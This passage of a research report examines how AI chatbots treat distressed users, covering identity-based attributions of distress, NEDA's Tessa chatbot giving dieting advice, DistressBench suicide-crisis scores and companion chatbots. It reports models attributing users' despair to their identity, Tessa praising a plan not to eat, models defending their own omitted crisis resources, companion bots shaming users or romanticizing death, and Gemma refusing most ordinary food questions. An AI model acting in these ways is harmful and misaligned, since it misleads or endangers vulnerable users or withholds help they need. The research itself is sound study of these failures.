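Fewer than 3% of immigrants got a resource meant for immigrants, although the figure was 4.0% on posts without suicide risk. LGBTQ+ writers mostly got the names of the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline, two well-known US helplines. The models' training data may have contained fewer mentions of a comparable service for immigrants. Even so, a reply that blames someone's despair on their immigration status and offers no resource for immigrants gives them a new problem without any help.

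The six models attributed distress to the writer's identity more often when the post had no suicidal content. On those posts, they attributed distress to a marginalized identity in 5.8% of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3%. The rate for immigrants was 14.3%. A likely reason is that more of each reply to a suicidal post is about safety, which leaves less room for explanations.

These rates depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano. One of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions, confirmed 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged, and found none in the 25 replies it had not flagged. False alarms therefore seem rare, though the judge also flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to r/SuicideWatch posts that had no identity sentence. Missed cases are harder to rule out, because finding none in 25 is compatible with up to about 11% of unflagged replies containing an attribution. Since nearly all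 replies were unflagged, the true rate could be considerably higher than the reported one.

### What clinician-written instructions changed

Under the other set of instructions, which the researchers developed with a clinician, each model had to sort the post into one of three levels of concern and follow that level's protocol. In a crisis, the reply had to stay under about 150 words, express concern, name 988 and 911, encourage contact with a trusted person and ask whether the writer was safe. It could not include general advice or coping exercises.

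With these instructions, the models named crisis resources in 93–100% of replies, and the share of replies with any of the 29 risks fell to 1–5%. The share that attributed the writer's distress to their identity fell to 0.3% on r/SuicideWatch posts and 0.8% on self-harm posts. The instructions do not mention identity, so this share probably fell because a short, scripted reply has little room to explain why someone is suffering. Disabled writers benefited less. On r/SuicideWatch posts, Qwen's rate of attributing distress to disability fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and MedGemma's rose slightly, from 1.4% to 1.8%.

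The drawback is that the models also engaged less with identity in general. A reply that never mentions that the person is trans avoids misusing that fact, but is also unlikely to name Trans Lifeline. This may be a good tradeoff in an emergency, when a brief reply that gets someone to a human helps more than a personal one. It is less suitable for someone who is lonely but in no danger, and who may have mentioned their identity because they wanted to talk about it.

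### Whether the older gap has closed

Goel and colleagues suggest that demographic gaps may have shrunk as models and their safety training improved. That is possible, but comparing their results with the 2024 results from Gabriel and colleagues cannot confirm it. Gabriel and colleagues measured warmth, which Goel and colleagues did not score. The 2024 gap also appeared in replies to real posts, whereas Goel and colleagues added an identity to posts that had none. When Gabriel and colleagues added cues in a similar way, GPT-4's replies also barely changed, so the closest available comparison shows little earlier gap that could have shrunk.

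Nobody appears to have used a newer model to repeat the comparison of real posts. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gives some reason to expect differences, since the models it tested expressed different kinds of empathy depending on how the user was described. In one example, a woman from a Confucian culture got a more culturally grounded reply, while a man from an English-speaking culture got one focused on solving the problem.

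Repeating the test with the same empathy measure could also mislead. Under Sharma and colleagues' framework, naming an experience that the responder has inferred counts as strong interpretation, so the line about "your immigration status" could earn full marks. Goel and colleagues point out that if newer models score higher on empathy toward marginalized users, part of the improvement may come from such assumptions. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models which score empathy tend to ignore the original post. Automated scoring therefore makes the problem worse, because a scorer that ignores the post cannot detect that the writer never mentioned immigration problems.

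This probably had little effect on the 2024 results. In the test with added cues, GPT-4's replies to the unaltered posts averaged 1.39 for emotional reaction, 0.12 for exploration and 0.53 overall, which leaves about 0.08 for interpretation. The psychologists had rated a different set of GPT-4 replies between 0.75 and 0.93 for interpretation on the same scale. The classifiers seem to have missed most of the interpretation in GPT-4's writing, so the racial gap they measured was mainly a gap in expressed warmth.

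Telling GPT-4 to take race into account removed the significant differences in empathy, but it may also make the model more likely to bring up race when the writer did not. No one has tested the two effects together. A better audit would have human raters read the post and score each reply for both its warmth and what it attributes the distress to.

### Paying attention to identity without assuming a cause

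Supporters have good reasons to think about identity. According to minority stress theory, stigma, prejudice and discrimination add to the ordinary stresses of life, and Goel and colleagues accept this as a well-supported explanation of why some groups have worse mental health. The Trevor Project's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026), which covered more than 16,000 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24, attributes their higher suicide risk to mistreatment and stigma rather than to who they are. The Trevor Project's *Latest Research* reports that 90% of them said recent anti-LGBTQ+ laws, policies and debates had caused them stress or anxiety. Among LGBTQ+ young people of color, those who had faced discrimination over both their race and their sexuality or gender were more likely to have considered or attempted suicide.

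None of this shows why a particular person is in distress. Suppose discrimination is the main cause for 30% of the immigrants who write to a chatbot in despair. That would be a serious social problem, but a model that blamed discrimination every time would be wrong about the other 70%. Goel and colleagues compare such replies to "compassionate othering", a term other researchers have used for medical students' stories about refugee patients. The stories were sympathetic but presented the patients mainly through the hardships that refugees are presumed to have.

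Part of the effect probably arises because the audit's added sentence seems relevant. People usually mention things for a reason, so a human reader might well assume that "I'm an immigrant." matters if it opens a message about suicide. But the models attributed distress to being a student or a teacher in at most 1.4% of replies, even though "I'm a student." is just as abrupt and plenty of students are in distress about their studies. Assuming that the added sentence matters also doesn't justify leaving out the rent. A reply to another post kept the writer's trauma and money problems and added the toll of "systemic stress" on Black mental health. That may be presumptuous, but it is better than replacing what the writer said.

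Asking about the role of a person's identity is usually better than making assumptions about it or not mentioning it. Guidance on culturally informed care recommends that clinicians ask patients how they explain their own difficulties, and a chatbot could do the same by asking, "Does being an immigrant have anything to do with how you're feeling?" The user can then talk about discrimination, or say that the worry is something else, such as rent. In an acute crisis, the question can wait until the person is safe.

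No one knows how much harm the attributions do. Goel and colleagues tested whether the post supported the explanation, not whether the explanation was true, and no users read the replies. Some people might feel understood. Others might stop replying, which is especially dangerous if they have not yet reached a crisis service. Someone might also come to believe the explanation and see a problem they could have solved, such as a rent payment, as the result of something they cannot change.

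### Research with LGBTQ+ users

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, found a similar pattern in the consumer version of ChatGPT. In March 2026 they took 50 real questions from Counsel Chat, a site where therapists answer the public, and gave them to ChatGPT 5.3 in three versions, one unchanged, one written as if from a straight person and one as if from an LGBTQ+ person. They ran each version three times and counted a behavior if it appeared in any reply.

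ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was broadly the same in all versions of the questions. It mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 questions when the writer was LGBTQ+, but for only 2 when the writer was straight. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary in 9 of the LGBTQ+ cases and none of the straight ones. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT brought up past rejection and a habit of using humor "as a social shield". The researchers classed two cases as discriminatory. In one of them, ChatGPT gave a gay man with chronic pain and depression generalizations about what many gay men rely on.

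In one LGBTQ+ case, ChatGPT's replies also left out useful content. A lesbian asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. In all three runs, ChatGPT comforted the mother but offered practical strategies only if she asked again. It did not hold back the strategies when given the original question. This was a single case in 50, so the difference could be due to chance.

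The counts are not directly comparable with Goel and colleagues' rates, because counting a behavior that appears in any of three replies raises the numbers. The example prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "I identify as straight" but "I am a lesbian", and the more formal phrase might draw a different response whatever the identity. In one strange error, ChatGPT answered a woman as if she had said she was bisexual. Her question, which the researchers had left unchanged, asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication might be causing them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats is one possible explanation, since the researchers used the app's default settings, though they opened a new chat every time.

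Many LGBTQ+ people already use chatbots for support. In one long-running Trevor Project study of young people, 40% said they had used a chatbot for mental health support, and in its national survey, 44% of those who had wanted mental health care in the past year could not get it. But LGBTQ+ people do not always use chatbots more than other people do. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about 15 health or relationship situations. The LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation, although the uncertainty range just included zero.

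Many participants who used a chatbot said they had no one else to ask or could not afford a therapist. Several expected less prejudice from a chatbot than from people. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area said she would feel more comfortable asking an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" about being non-binary than asking someone she knew. Only two participants gave a model's social biases as a reason for avoiding it. A user who believes a chatbot is neutral has less reason to question its explanation of why they are unhappy.

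Only a third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. One trans man said he avoided mentioning his identity because he feared the government might use the record to track transgender people. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, with only 21 transgender participants, and were recruited online. Still, the results suggest that some people leave out something relevant, or never write at all, because they do not trust the system, and a test of replies cannot measure this.

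Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 other people who used chatbots at least weekly. Some of the LGBTQ+ participants valued the kind of attention to identity that looks presumptuous in the audits. One came out to friends, who replied that being gay was not normal. The participant then asked a chatbot whether something was wrong with them, and was greatly comforted when it said no. In Callihoo and colleagues' test, a woman wrote about loneliness and a recent stay in hospital, without suggesting that being a lesbian was a problem. ChatGPT 5.3 gave her similar reassurance that nothing about being a lesbian was a problem.

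Ten of the LGBTQ+ participants, and none of the straight ones, used chatbots to practice social situations. A lesbian participant rehearsed coming out to her brother with the chatbot playing him. It reacted kindly and so did he, but she said afterwards that she had been lucky and that it was risky to expect a person to react as the chatbot had. The interviewees' main complaint was that the advice was too general. Ma and colleagues warn that general advice can be dangerous when a chatbot encourages someone to come out to unsupportive parents, because whether that is safe depends on the family and on whether the person has somewhere else to live.

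## Tessa, the eating-disorder helpline chatbot

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, took Tessa off its website because the chatbot had given dieting advice. There is no evidence that Tessa answered some groups differently from others. But dieting advice that suits most people can be dangerous to people with eating disorders, and NEDA was promoting Tessa to them while it closed its human helpline.

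### The helpline and its closure

The helpline began in 1999, according to NEDA's closure notice. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, as reported in NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023). It had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders.

Contacts to the helpline more than doubled after the pandemic began, and more of them involved suicide, abuse or medical emergencies. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. Managers also told volunteers that new duties to report self-harm and child abuse had raised NEDA's legal risk and insurance costs.

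On March 27, 2023, the staff told NEDA that they had formed a union. Four days later they learned they would lose their jobs. NEDA denied any connection between the two. In *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (Tech Workers Coalition, 2023), the workers accuse NEDA of breaking labor law and replacing them with a chatbot.

Whether Tessa was a replacement for the helpline is also disputed. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, called that idea "simply not true" in an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). But her March 31 email to volunteers announced a pivot to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). On a call the same day, NEDA's board chair told staff to expect a "transition to Tessa" around June 1.

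### The program that researchers tested

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa with NEDA funding. Tessa delivered a prevention course called Body Positive, with an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. It was rule-based, meaning it could send only messages people had written in advance.

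The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues excluded trial volunteers who seemed to have a disorder already and told them how to reach NEDA's treatment database and helpline (*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, 2022). They therefore relied on the helpline for the people Tessa was not meant to serve.

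*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot or a waitlist. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, a small effect. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13 at six months). For example, if 80% of the waitlist group had stayed free of one, about 90% of the chatbot group would have. A waitlist is an easy comparison because the people on it get nothing, but this was still better evidence than most mental health chatbots had.

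Tessa's scripted replies could also be inappropriate. One user answered a prompt for a small healthy eating goal with "Don't eat" and received a reply telling her to pat herself on the back. Chan and colleagues found such errors by reviewing transcripts containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, which took at most 60 hours over six months. They replaced the praise with a neutral thank-you, which still did not address the user's plan not to eat. They also recommended reviewing transcripts even after a program is finished, because later changes can introduce new faults.

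*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because an algorithm classified the tone of users' comments. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped to choose between prewritten replies, so this version could not generate a dangerous plan itself, although it could praise a user's.

### The upgrade and the dieting advice

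NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. That year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. In the researchers' version, Tessa usually responded to questions outside its script by apologizing and returning to the course, but the new feature allowed it to compose an answer.

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said NEDA was never told about it and would have refused. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she says the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and quotes Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had produced such content. It is impossible to tell who is right without the contract. The researchers also seem not to have known about the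 change, because Fitzsimmons-Craft was still telling NPR in May 2023 that Tessa could not "go off the rails".

Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organization, had already reported in October 2022 that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Rauws said this advice came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

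In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its list of ideas included "healthy eating habits", so she asked for details. By her account, Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* adds that Tessa recommended measuring body fat with calipers. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

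Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% the week before, that "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were "off messaging". The percentage is not very reassuring, because the total includes the unusual traffic and all the messages that had nothing to do with weight. NEDA did not report the more important figure, which is how often Tessa gave dieting advice to people who asked about food or weight. Some of the extra visitors probably were testing Tessa, since NPR had just reported the helpline's closure, but Maxwell's questions, as she describes them, were ones that any visitor might ask.

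### How identical advice does unequal harm

Maxwell herself said that the advice "might sound benign to the general listener". A daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories is a standard recommendation for losing one to two pounds a week. But it gives someone who already restricts food a numerical target and a reason to keep going. People with eating disorders may also see restriction as progress rather than a symptom, so they may not recognize the advice as dangerous. It probably also seemed more trustworthy because it came from an eating disorder charity.

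Suppose a general diet app and an eating disorder charity each give this advice to 1,000 people, and 5% of the app's users and 60% of the charity's have an eating disorder. If the advice makes one in ten people with an eating disorder worse, it harms 5 of the app's users and 60 of the charity's.

A counterfactual audit would miss this problem if Tessa recommended the same calorie deficit regardless of who seemed to be asking, because the measured gap would be zero. Scoring for accuracy would also miss it, because the arithmetic of the deficit is correct. Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal messages would not catch it either, because nobody in the conversation mentions suicide.

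To detect the problem, an audit has to score each reply by its likely effect on the reader. Wang, Chu and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, did this for three recent open models in *Safer for Whom?* (2026). They took 97 real questions from an eating disorder forum and sent each one to the models alone and with 16 short user biographies. An LLM judge rated the risk of every reply in seven categories, such as encouraging disordered behavior, and they combined the ratings into a safety score out of 100.

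High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question had no biography, even though many questions contained hints such as the forum's jargon for a goal weight. Scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the biography mentioned an eating disorder. This improvement does little for people who don't know they have an eating disorder or don't want to say so.

The models also protected some users less than others. Gaps by race and gender were mostly under five points, but scores were about 15 points lower for users with a high body mass index (BMI) than for those with a low one, and 25 points lower with Qwen. Fifteen points is roughly the difference between low and medium risk in two of the seven categories. More caution toward underweight users makes sense, since further weight loss is more dangerous for them. But heavier people can also have severe eating disorders, which a model will miss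 if it relies on thinness as a sign. The size of the BMI gap is uncertain because the clinician who checked the judge's ratings saw only replies to questions that didn't include biographies.

Even harmless requests can get unsafe advice. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician rated replies from three small, older models to requests such as what to eat today. She judged about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, but only 4% of Qwen's. These figures are rough because there were just over 20 replies per model. Gemma refused 94% of ordinary requests that came with a risky context, such as someone with anorexia asking whether they could eat butter. The clinician rated the refusals she saw as safe, but refusing is not a full solution, because a person who is afraid of butter may need to hear that eating it is fine.

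The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites evidence that ChatGPT-5 may recognize eating disorders in written case descriptions more consistently than clinicians do. However, these descriptions list symptoms that someone asking for a meal plan usually doesn't mention.

### Testing the change before release

*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, uses Tessa's 2023 suspension to argue that chatbots can fail even after randomized trials. Tessa's trial tested a version without the generative feature, so it provided no evidence about the upgraded version.

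A basic check would have been to send the comments from the earlier transcripts to both versions and read every reply that changed. But most of those comments responded to scripted prompts, so the test would also have needed questions that people with eating disorders ask unprompted, including ordinary ones about snacks, calories and weight. NEDA's helpline staff and volunteers, who were still working there in 2022, could have written these questions. Some tests would have needed several turns, because Maxwell got the worst advice only after asking for more detail. The tests would also have needed to cover children, men and people at higher weights, whom the original course was not designed for or might not identify as ill.

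Clinicians would then have had to judge whether each reply was safe for someone with an eating disorder. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 100 replies has about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one, and a test of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. Testers would have needed fewer replies if they had concentrated on questions about food and weight. NEDA says it did not know about the change, in which case it could not have arranged such a test. A contract for this kind of service should therefore require the vendor to get approval before changing how replies are produced.

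### What the human service provided

Katy Meta, a helpline volunteer, told NPR about a suicidal girl who said she was 11. The girl had told her parents about her eating disorder, and they replied that they "didn't believe in eating disorders". A volunteer could respond to all of this at once, while Tessa had a body-image course for adult women and a crisis module triggered by keywords. Tessa also reached far fewer people than the helpline, with 5,289 users in about 15 months.

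The National Alliance for Eating Disorders' *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) says that the Alliance took over NEDA's phone number and that licensed therapists answer the calls. Calls to the Alliance rose by 75% in a year, and 32% of people seeking help were under 18. But Meta had said that the online chat was the only outlet for many young users. NEDA's *Get Help* page now lists other organizations' helplines, but for people who are not in crisis it gives only phone numbers, which someone who cannot talk aloud at home may find hard to use.

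Later eating disorder services have been more cautious about generative AI. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a rule-based chatbot over six months of public use. The 230 people who completed the main survey gave it average satisfaction ratings of 76 in Australia and 79 in Canada. They chose to respond and were mostly young women and nonbinary people, so the survey cannot show how well JEM served other groups or people who stopped using it.

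Generative chatbots may still have a role in treatment. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, Xi (2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waitlist. But a chatbot built and tested for treatment is different from one that is given a generative feature after its trial. People also continue to ask general chatbots about dieting, and in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) report that the answers could be making eating disorders worse.

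### Why deaths and lawsuits cannot give rates

Press reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to deaths and other serious harm. Such cases can establish that a kind of failure happens, and chat logs can show how a conversation developed. A lawsuit may also force a company to disclose what it knew. This evidence is a good reason to investigate a product, but it does not show which groups are harmed most often.

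Calculating the rate of harm in each group requires knowing how many people in it used the system and how many were harmed. Public cases give an incomplete count of the people harmed and usually no count of users. Tessa's faults became public because Ostroff and Maxwell worked in the field and recognized bad advice. A teenager who wanted to lose weight might have been pleased with the same reply and had no reason to complain. The news accounts document dangerous advice but do not identify anyone who became ill because of it. The lack of identified cases is weak evidence that nobody did.

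Deaths are harder to overlook, but a chatbot's part in them can still go unnoticed. For it to become public, a relative has to find the conversation, suspect that it mattered, and have the money, time and confidence to contact a lawyer or reporter. Suppose two groups each have a million users and 20 deaths in which a chatbot played a part. If half of the first group's cases become public but only a tenth of the second's, the first group will have ten known deaths and the second two. The first group would then appear to face five times the risk, even though the risks are equal.

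It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot caused a death, because many people are already suicidal when they write to one. Some of them will die whatever it replies. Others may be alive because of a reply, but those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

Collecting more reports does not remove these biases. The AI Incident Database lists several press articles under the Tessa incident, including *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), but it may have no entry for a failure that no journalist covered. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported a search of academic databases, news media and technology journalism for harms from chatbots, and called the result "necessarily anecdotal" because there had been no systematic monitoring. To estimate rates of harm by group, researchers would need to follow a representative sample of users, record who they are and what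 happens to them, and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Even a trial with 700 participants, like Tessa's, would be far too small to compare rare outcomes such as deaths.

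## How current chatbots handle suicidal users

Public cases cannot show how often chatbots fail suicidal users, so researchers write test conversations, send them to many models and score the replies. These tests give a good picture of what models do well and badly on average, but much less information about differences between groups, because most use only English and assume that the user lives in the United States. Goel and colleagues found that a stated identity barely changed how often models recognized suicide risk, but a user's age, language, country and way of describing distress could also matter.

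### DistressBench

In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages, which range from hints that something is wrong to explicit plans. About 40% of the conversations have a single message, and nearly all the rest have three. In the longer ones, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies, and only the last reply counts toward the score.

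For each conversation, a clinician set out what a good reply should do, in about ten criteria on average, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the criteria, but the clinicians reworded almost nine in ten and added many of their own. Three LLM judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight:

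score = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of the i-th criterion, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a conversation has five criteria: recognizing the suicidal thoughts (weight 15), showing compassion (12), naming the 988 lifeline (18), suggesting a way to get through the next hour (10) and not lecturing (5). A reply that meets all of them except naming the lifeline scores 42 out of 60, or 70%. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, with three attempts at each.

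The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median score was 71.4%, and the older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. Replies that the clinicians wrote or edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria, so this mainly shows that the criteria can be met. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

The criteria fall into seven dimensions, and the models' scores varied widely between them:

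| Dimension | Median model (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not shaming or lecturing | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Resources the user can act on | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| De-escalation (steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Disclaimers (stating that the chatbot is not a clinician) | 8.3 | 84.6 |

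Models are good at avoiding harmful replies and worse at giving practical help. A test that only checked for refusals or dangerous content would have rated most of them nearly perfect. The low figure for disclaimers matters less than it seems. Disclaimers carry only about 5% of the total weight, and they appear throughout the test largely because the drafting model put one in every list.

Longer replies tend to score higher because they have room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and the model fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment may go too far, because naming a crisis line makes a reply longer. But 747 words is a lot to read in a crisis, and is about five times the limit in the clinician-developed instructions that Goel and colleagues tested. The score was also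 only weakly related to whether clinicians would have sent the reply, although the clinicians hardly agreed with each other about that.

### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

A model may recognize that someone is suicidal and still not tell them properly where to get help. Rein and colleagues examined the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the model missed at least one criterion about resources. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

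A reply can miss a criterion and still offer some help, so the share of these users who got no help may be lower than a third. For example, a reply that only suggests talking to a professional fails a criterion that calls for a particular service or safety step. The researchers therefore searched a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed criterion for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person. An LLM did the first pass, and one of the researchers checked 20 of them.

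| Among the 200 conversations | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help at any point | 94.5 |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0 |
| A crisis line or emergency service at any point | 77.0 |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0 |
| No route at all | 5.5 |

If the sample is representative, models recognized a crisis but never pointed to human help in about 2% of conversations (5.5% of 35.3%). That is far better than 35%, but 2% of the million people a week in OpenAI's estimate would be 20,000 people a week.

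Some of the missed criteria are also debatable. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had told the user earlier how to get help but did not repeat this in its final reply. The test counts this as a failure, although the user could scroll up to find it. However, the 35.3% leaves out conversations where the model did not fully recognize the crisis, which were about a third of the total. The researchers did not check in how many of those the model offered help.

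The omissions do not seem to come from a lack of ability. When Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply next to one that met a criterion its reply had missed, the model could usually tell which reply met the criterion but still preferred its own. When the missing item was a resource, 39% of the explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. Those explanations may be wrong, or it may sometimes be reasonable to think that another referral would not help. This is a clinical question that the study cannot settle.

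### Minors and adults

Models scored almost the same for minors and adults, averaging 0.707 on the 209 conversations with users under 18 and 0.710 on the 509 with adults. Only two of the 25 models had a significant gap, both scoring about three percentage points higher with adults.

Rein and colleagues warn that this result is weaker than it appears. The conversations with minors reflect how young people talk, but the criteria for resources do not cover minors' specific needs. A reply could therefore get full marks without addressing, for example, whether a 13-year-old has an adult they can safely tell. The minors and adults also have different conversations, so the comparison is not a counterfactual audit. If the minors' conversations were easier, equal scores could hide worse treatment of minors.

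Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that major chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content. It still rated their overall risk to teens as unacceptable because they could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. The review did not compare teens with adults, so it provides no evidence that chatbots serve teens worse, but it suggests that treating teens the same as adults may not be good enough.

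### What the user says about their risk

Of two people at similar risk of suicide, one may mention a past attempt while the other says only that nothing will ever get better. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether such differences change a chatbot's reply. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played five fictional clients, each of whom revealed seven known risk factors, one per message and in a different random order. The therapists put each disclosure in their own words and recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

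The only model tested was OLMo-2-32b, an open model that is now old. It almost always showed empathy but explicitly acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of first replies about past self-harm and only 27% of first replies about past suicidal thoughts. It gave a specific resource in 41% of all replies. The odds of getting a resource were 22 to 40 times higher for clients who mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a past attempt than for those who mentioned hopelessness.

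Some of this variation is sensible, because a past attempt is a stronger reason to suggest a crisis line than a lost job is. But hopelessness is also a risk factor, and someone who never uses the word "suicide" may need the crisis line just as much. Chatbots also acknowledge the risk less often when someone mentions past suicidal thoughts than when they mention self-harm, which is harder to justify.

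The model also became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. For a message about self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Judd and colleagues worry that users may take this as rejection and stop seeking help. Each message both lengthened the conversation and added a new risk factor, so either may have caused the drop. The model did get better at acknowledging risk as the conversation went on.

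Other tests confirm that indirect signs are a weak point. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,046 mental health messages. Several were reliable when the user stated the crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and often gave replies that did not fit the user's situation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a test built on longer conversations with trained psychologists. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots agreed with experts about very low and very high risk but failed to distinguish the levels in between. If some groups speak less openly about suicide than others, they would get worse help even from a model that treats identical messages the same way. None of these studies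 measured whether this happens.

A safety filter can also fail some users more than others. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, 13% in those about psychosis, and under 1% in those about suicidal thoughts or plans. The filter seems to have reacted to agitation. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts. DistressBench tested both models through a developer interface, and the consumer app may behave differently.

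### Companion chatbots and six simulated users

Companion chatbots are products such as Replika and Character.AI that play a friend, partner or other character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared them with general chatbots. A language model played six fictional people in Singapore, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5).

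An LLM judge counted harmful behaviors in the replies, such as dismissing the risk, shaming the user or taking the place of other people in the user's life. Companion chatbots averaged 15.1 per conversation and general chatbots 5.0. General chatbots varied widely. Grok averaged 12.0, the same as the companion chatbot Replika, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude 1.4. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion chatbots referred them to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations and general chatbots in 82.9%.

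The number of harmful behaviors also varied with the user:

| Simulated user | Companion, thoughts | Companion, plan | General, thoughts | General, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Boy, 17 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Woman, 26 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

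When the user had a plan, companion chatbots showed over three times as many harmful behaviors toward the widow as toward the 26-year-old woman. But when the users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the younger woman fared worse. The widow got more replies that romanticized death or offered the chatbot as a substitute for other people, while reserved men and boys got more replies that shamed them.

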